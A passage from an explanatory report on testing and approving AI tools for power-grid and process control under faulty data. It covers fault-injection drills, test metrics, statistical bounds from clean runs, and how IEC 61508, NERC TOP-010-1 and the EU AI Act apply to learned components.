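To find such shared parts, engineers can list the sensors, links, clocks and power supplies that each fallback needs and compare them with the AI's. Power supplies are easy to overlook because batteries keep equipment running at first when the supply fails. One situation in the FERC study is a blackout that outlasts the backup power at many substations. Their RTUs then stop sending data, and the AI, the conventional tools and the backup control centre all lose their readings from those substations. FERC therefore recommends that the most important sites have backup power that lasts longer than the usual batteries.

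## Testing and approving AI for degraded conditions

A utility can check whether its AI, monitor and fallback work together by deliberately giving them faulty data, a method called fault injection. Engineers have long used it on conventional equipment. It also works for AI, but the results are harder to generalise because a learned program may cope with a reading that freezes for two minutes and fail when it freezes for three.

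### From a fault list to a drill

The programme starts with a list of credible data faults. Engineers follow each measurement from the sensor to the screen and write down how it could go missing, freeze, conflict with other readings, or agree with them and still be wrong. Incident records add faults that few people would think of, such as the backup database with shifted indexes. The list should also record which signals share a transformer, an RTU, a link or a clock.

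Engineers then inject the faults one at a time, in replays and simulations. In a replay, the tool receives recorded telemetry from real days with some values altered. The data are realistic, but the recorded grid can't react to the tool's advice. A simulated grid does react, though only as accurately as its model allows. In both cases, the fault should enter where it would arise in operation. If engineers write a frozen value straight into the AI's input, they bypass the gateway that might have dropped the value's quality flag.

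The next tests combine faults. A tool with 200 inputs has 19,900 possible pairs, so nobody can test every pair under every condition. Engineers can start with signals that share equipment, then add pairs in which one fault hides another, such as a stale flow reading that hides a burst main. They also need to vary the timing, because the Qantas computers handled single spikes but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Some runs should combine a data fault with an equipment fault, since one storm can disable both a power line and a communications link.

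A tool that passes can then run alongside live operations without authority. It reads live telemetry, but its recommendations go to a log rather than to the operators, who might otherwise start relying on them. Such a trial can reveal faults that nobody had listed, but only slowly. If serious data faults occur at random about twice a year, a six-month trial has a 37% chance of containing none. Because nobody follows the advice, engineers still need a simulation to estimate how following it would have affected the grid.

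The last step is to drill operators on what to do when the tool fails. In some drills the tool goes blank, and in others it keeps giving advice based on a frozen reading. The second kind is harder because operators have to notice the failure before they can respond to it. After each AI model update, engineers need to repeat at least the fault-injection tests, because retraining can change how the model reacts to faults it used to handle.

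### A sample test table

Suppose operators use a tool to check whether line A would stay within its limit if line B were lost. In the earlier example, line A carries 250 MW and would carry 370 MW after the loss, against a limit of 400 MW. The answer "safe" is correct as long as line A carries no more than 280 MW before the loss.

Flows are steady in the quiet tests. In the stressed tests, the flow on line A, which has two meters, rises by 20 MW a minute for five minutes, so an answer of "safe" becomes wrong after 90 seconds. As in the earlier ladder of operating modes, the tool must withdraw its advice when a key reading is more than 75 seconds old or when two sources differ by more than 20 MW.

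| Fault | Quiet, 1 minute | Quiet, 15 minutes | Stressed, 1 minute | Stressed, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails, and both readings freeze with their old time stamps | Keep advising, show the age | Withdraw the advice after 75 seconds | Keep advising, show the age | Withdraw the advice after 75 seconds, 15 seconds before it becomes wrong |
| One reading freezes, but a gateway keeps adding new time stamps | Keep advising. The fault is invisible and harmless | The same | Keep advising. The readings differ by 20 MW at the end | Withdraw the advice just after 60 seconds, when the readings differ by more than 20 MW |
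| One meter reads 40 MW too low | Withdraw the advice at once, show both readings | The same | The same | The same |
| Both meters read 40 MW too low | The advice is right but overstates the margin | The same | The same | The advice is wrong from 1.5 to 3.5 minutes, unless a third source exposes the error |

Without the one-minute tests of frozen readings, a tool that withdraws its advice at every brief interruption would look excellent. In the last row, a tool that reads only these two meters cannot detect the error. The test is still useful because the utility then has to decide whether to add an independent source or accept the risk.

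Engineers should write down the expected behaviour before the tests, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the results. They should also run each of the 16 combinations many times, with different loads and starting times.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the fault | Time from the start of the fault until the tool or its monitor marks the data as unreliable | An average over detected faults leaves out the faults that nobody detected |
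| Share of confident wrong recommendations | Wrong recommendations without a warning, divided by all runs with a fault | A tool that rarely answers gets a low share |
| Rate of abstention | Runs without a recommendation, divided by all runs, separately for healthy and faulty data | A tool that always abstains never gives wrong advice |
| Time to reach a safe mode | Time from the start of the fault until nobody and nothing acts on the faulty data | The figure means little without the time until the system becomes unsafe |

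Suppose engineers test two tools on 100 faults each. The first answers 90 times and is confidently wrong 9 times. The second answers 20 times and is confidently wrong 6 times. The second is confidently wrong on fewer of the faults (6% against 9%) but in more of the answers it gives (30% against 10%). A test report therefore needs to give confident errors both as a share of all faults and as a share of answers.

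In the stressed tests above, operators have 90 seconds before the advice becomes wrong. If the monitor detects the fault after 60 seconds and operators take another 45 to stop using the advice, they are 15 seconds too late.

### Why average accuracy hides the failures that matter

A tool that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 105,120 a year. Suppose 315 of them, or 0.3%, fall in periods when the data are faulty and the grid is under stress.

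| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the 104,805 ordinary cases | 105 (0.1%) | 419 (0.4%) |
| Wrong in the 315 cases with faulty data and stress | 252 (80%) | 32 (10%) |
| Average accuracy | 99.66% | 99.57% |

Tool 1 has the higher average accuracy but gives about eight times as many wrong recommendations in the dangerous periods. Training that only minimises average error has the same weakness, because the 315 cases hardly affect the average. Engineers should therefore report results separately for each combination of fault, duration and stress.

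### What a clean test proves

Suppose every run has the same unknown probability *p* of failure, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n* for large *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Mylonas and colleagues saw no broken rules in 1,416 runs, so their bound is about 0.2%, or one failure in 470 runs.

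A claim of less than one failure in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean runs, and one in 100,000 needs about 300,000. A single failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 / *n*. If engineers then fix the tool, they have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different program. Small tests prove little. Even if all six crews in a drill notice the failed tool, the exact upper bound on the probability that a crew misses it is 39%.

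#### Runs that resemble one another

The 1,416 runs were not fully independent, because they repeated a set of 118 tasks about 12 times each, across four language models. If all 12 runs of a task always ended the same way, the test would contain only 118 independent results, and the bound would be 2.5%. For cases in between, statisticians estimate an effective number of runs:

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

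Here *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With *m* = 12 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,416 runs are equivalent to about 218 independent runs, and the bound is 1.4%. Replays have the same problem, because 500 test runs cut from one stormy day share the same weather, network layout and sensor errors.

#### Faults that nobody tested

The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 1% of the situations in which operators will use the tool involve a fault that the tests left out. In the worst case, the tool fails in all of them, and the overall bound becomes

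0.99 × 0.21% + 1% ≈ 1.2%.

Ten times as many clean runs would lower this only to 1.02%, whereas adding the missing fault to the tests could remove most of the remaining risk. But the 1% is a guess, because nobody knows the true share of untested situations.

Part 7 of IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard, uses the same arithmetic for conventional software. It requires that the test cases follow the same distribution as real operation, that the runs are independent, and that the testers would detect any failure. The first two conditions will be hard to meet when testing how an AI handles rare data faults.

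### Standards for safety functions

IEC 61508 covers safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, such as stopping the pumps before a reservoir overflows. It sorts them into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that rarely have to act, SIL 2 requires fewer than one failure per 100 times the function is needed, and SIL 3 fewer than one per 1,000. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as oil refining and gas processing.

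Both standards require designers to specify what happens when the system detects a dangerous sensor fault. The equipment must either go to a safe state or keep running on the remaining healthy sensors while technicians make the repair within a set time. Designers must also account for faults the system does not detect, including common-cause failures.

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 leave open how to assess a learned model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in software for SIL 2 and above. This entry covers only software that uses AI to correct faults, though some engineers read it as a general ban on AI. An AI that advises control-room operators normally falls outside both standards as long as nobody relies on it as a safety function. If an ordinary control system does not meet IEC 61511, the standard lets a plant claim at most a tenfold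 reduction in risk from it, so the plant can't claim much safety from an AI inside that system.

The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that contains no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It divides AI technologies into three classes: those that engineers can assess with existing standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods exist yet.

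ISO/IEC is developing a successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. It registered the project for part 1 in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The planned scope keeps the three uses from TR 5469 and includes the effect of security threats on safety. Until the requirements are final, a manufacturer and an assessor have to agree case by case on what evidence is enough for a learned component.

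### Rules for control rooms in North America

NERC's rules require transmission operators to ensure that a real-time assessment is performed at least every 30 minutes. The assessment uses live data to evaluate the present state of the grid and what would happen after possible outages. ReliabilityFirst notes that an outside service may provide the assessment. The transmission operator remains responsible for it, even if a vendor's AI does part of the work.

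The most relevant rule on bad data is NERC's TOP-010-1, *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*. It requires transmission operators to have a procedure for evaluating data quality against set criteria, displaying that quality to their operators, and taking action with the data supplier when bad data affect the assessment. They also need criteria for the quality of the analysis. According to FERC, IRO-018-1 places the same duties on reliability coordinators.

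NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives example criteria for judging data quality, including whether a value is out of range, has not updated within a set time, or was entered by hand in place of telemetry. These criteria can catch missing and stale data, but they would not catch a wrong value that looks ordinary and agrees with other values. The standard sets no numerical limits and does not require an independent source.

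TOP-010-1 does not mention AI. Its examples for judging an analysis are solution tolerances, convergence, and mismatches with live data. These suit a conventional state estimator, but most neural networks have no convergence to check. If a utility uses an AI's output in its real-time assessment, the duty to check the quality of the analysis appears to apply, but the utility has to work out how to do that for a learned model.

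The standard also requires a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm program fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in August 2003. NERC dropped the word "independent" from an early draft, so the monitor can be part of the same system as the alarm program if the two do not fail together. An AI that ranks or summarises alarms needs a similar monitor, because its summary can stall while the alarm program works normally.

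The version of TOP-010-1 that applies in British Columbia generally requires transmission operators to keep evidence about analysis quality for only 30 days, so investigators may find little evidence if a problem with the analysis is discovered later. To test AI after rare faults, a utility would want to keep the inputs and outputs from unusual periods much longer.

National Law Review describes a separate NERC proposal, which FERC later approved, that covers communications. It requires utilities to have redundant data exchange inside their primary control centres, route it over diverse paths, and test the redundancy at least every 90 days. Redundancy reduces the risk that one failed component cuts off the data, but it does not show whether the data are correct.

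NERC's newest proposals on AI concern data centres as consumers of electricity. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposals would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. In October 2026, the proposals still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators.

The US standards agency NIST has started work on guidance for AI in critical infrastructure. The concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) lists graceful degradation, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing among its subjects. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring AI that checks for conditions outside those in which engineers have verified it. Another is an optimisation system that alerts its supervisors as its performance degrades. The note contains no requirements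 or thresholds yet. NIST also invited comments until 6 October 2026 on a general framework for evaluating AI systems.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

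The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, whether or not the technical standards are ready by then. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Act addresses faulty inputs in general terms. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself and its environment. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. They must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they set beforehand. A utility that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

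The Act does not specify which data faults a provider must test for, how long a frozen reading may remain in use, or what failure rate is acceptable. A provider could meet the general wording by testing with random missing values and never test a link failure that cuts off all data from a substation.

It may also be unclear whether a control-room tool is a safety component. The Act's recitals list systems that monitor water pressure as an example of one. A load forecast that a utility uses only to buy electricity probably isn't one, but a contingency adviser is harder to classify because its advice can prevent an overload or cause one. The European Commission (2026) has drafted guidelines with practical examples, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

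According to Legal 500, the high-risk duties apply to a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for systems intended for use by public authorities. Utilities will therefore need to know whether regular retraining counts as a significant design change. If it does not, a tool installed before December 2027 could remain exempt for years while its behaviour changes.

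### Can a learned component perform a safety function?

Engineers disagree about whether to certify learned components for safety functions or exclude them from those functions. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues for allowing some of them in safety functions. A working group of control-system suppliers contributed to this briefing, which supports research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The International Society of Automation hosted the group but does not endorse the briefing as its official position.

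The group draws a "bright line" between generative AI and other machine learning. In the most critical systems, generative AI may guide an operator but not act by itself. Other machine learning may act in a closed loop even there. One use the briefing lists is in advanced safety instrumented systems, which carry out safety functions in process plants. The briefing argues that engineers can test such machine learning because it can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

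The group also argues from history. In the early 2010s, American nuclear plants replaced some safety-related circuit boards with controllers whose software had well over 20,000 lines. Some engineers consider 20,000 lines the upper limit for formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Many licensing applications relied on performance tests instead of such a proof. If regulators accept conventional software that nobody can fully prove, they arguably should not demand a complete proof of a learned model.

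But determinism is a weak basis for drawing the line. A deterministic model that misreads a frozen value will make the same mistake every time, which makes it easy to reproduce but doesn't prevent it. Testers also can't cover every combination of inputs, since even 20 inputs with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. Developers can make a language model nearly deterministic too by switching off random word choice, but that alone would not make it safe.

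In one of the briefing's fictional examples, an AI assistant passes on a machine-learning forecast that leads an operator to let a charging station draw too much power, and the local line disconnects. This happens even though the forecast comes from a support vector machine, a conventional learning method that counts as acceptable, and a person makes the decision. According to the fictional investigation, a check against live SCADA data could have prevented the failure.

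The briefing also seems inconsistent on grid control. It recommends restricting AI that affects the functions of balancing authorities and reliability coordinators, yet it accepts autonomous machine learning in the most critical grid systems. The suppliers have a commercial interest in the result, since most of them already sell AI features.

Critics of certifying AI argue that its behaviour is hard to trace to written requirements. In conventional safety software, an assessor can trace a requirement, such as "stop the pumps at 4.8 m", to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to that requirement. Its safety case then depends largely on tests, which provide little evidence about faults outside the test set. This objection is much weaker for a small decision tree that an engineer can read in full,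 so the size and type of the model matter more than whether it learned from data.

The disagreement is narrower when a conventional safeguard surrounds the learned component. The briefing describes earlier industrial systems in which engineers put a simple, fully testable device around complex controllers. With this design, as with Simplex, the learned component itself needs no certificate.

Another compromise is to let the learned component order a shutdown but never block one. In the earlier reservoir calculation, a single conventional sensor failed to stop the pumps in about 1 in 230 cases. If an AI with its own sensors catches 90% of those failures, the rate falls to about 1 in 2,300. If it reads the same level sensor, it may catch none of them. This arrangement also causes more needless shutdowns. An AI that checks once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000 would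 stop the pumps about five times a year, which may be acceptable for filling a reservoir but not for supplying a hospital.
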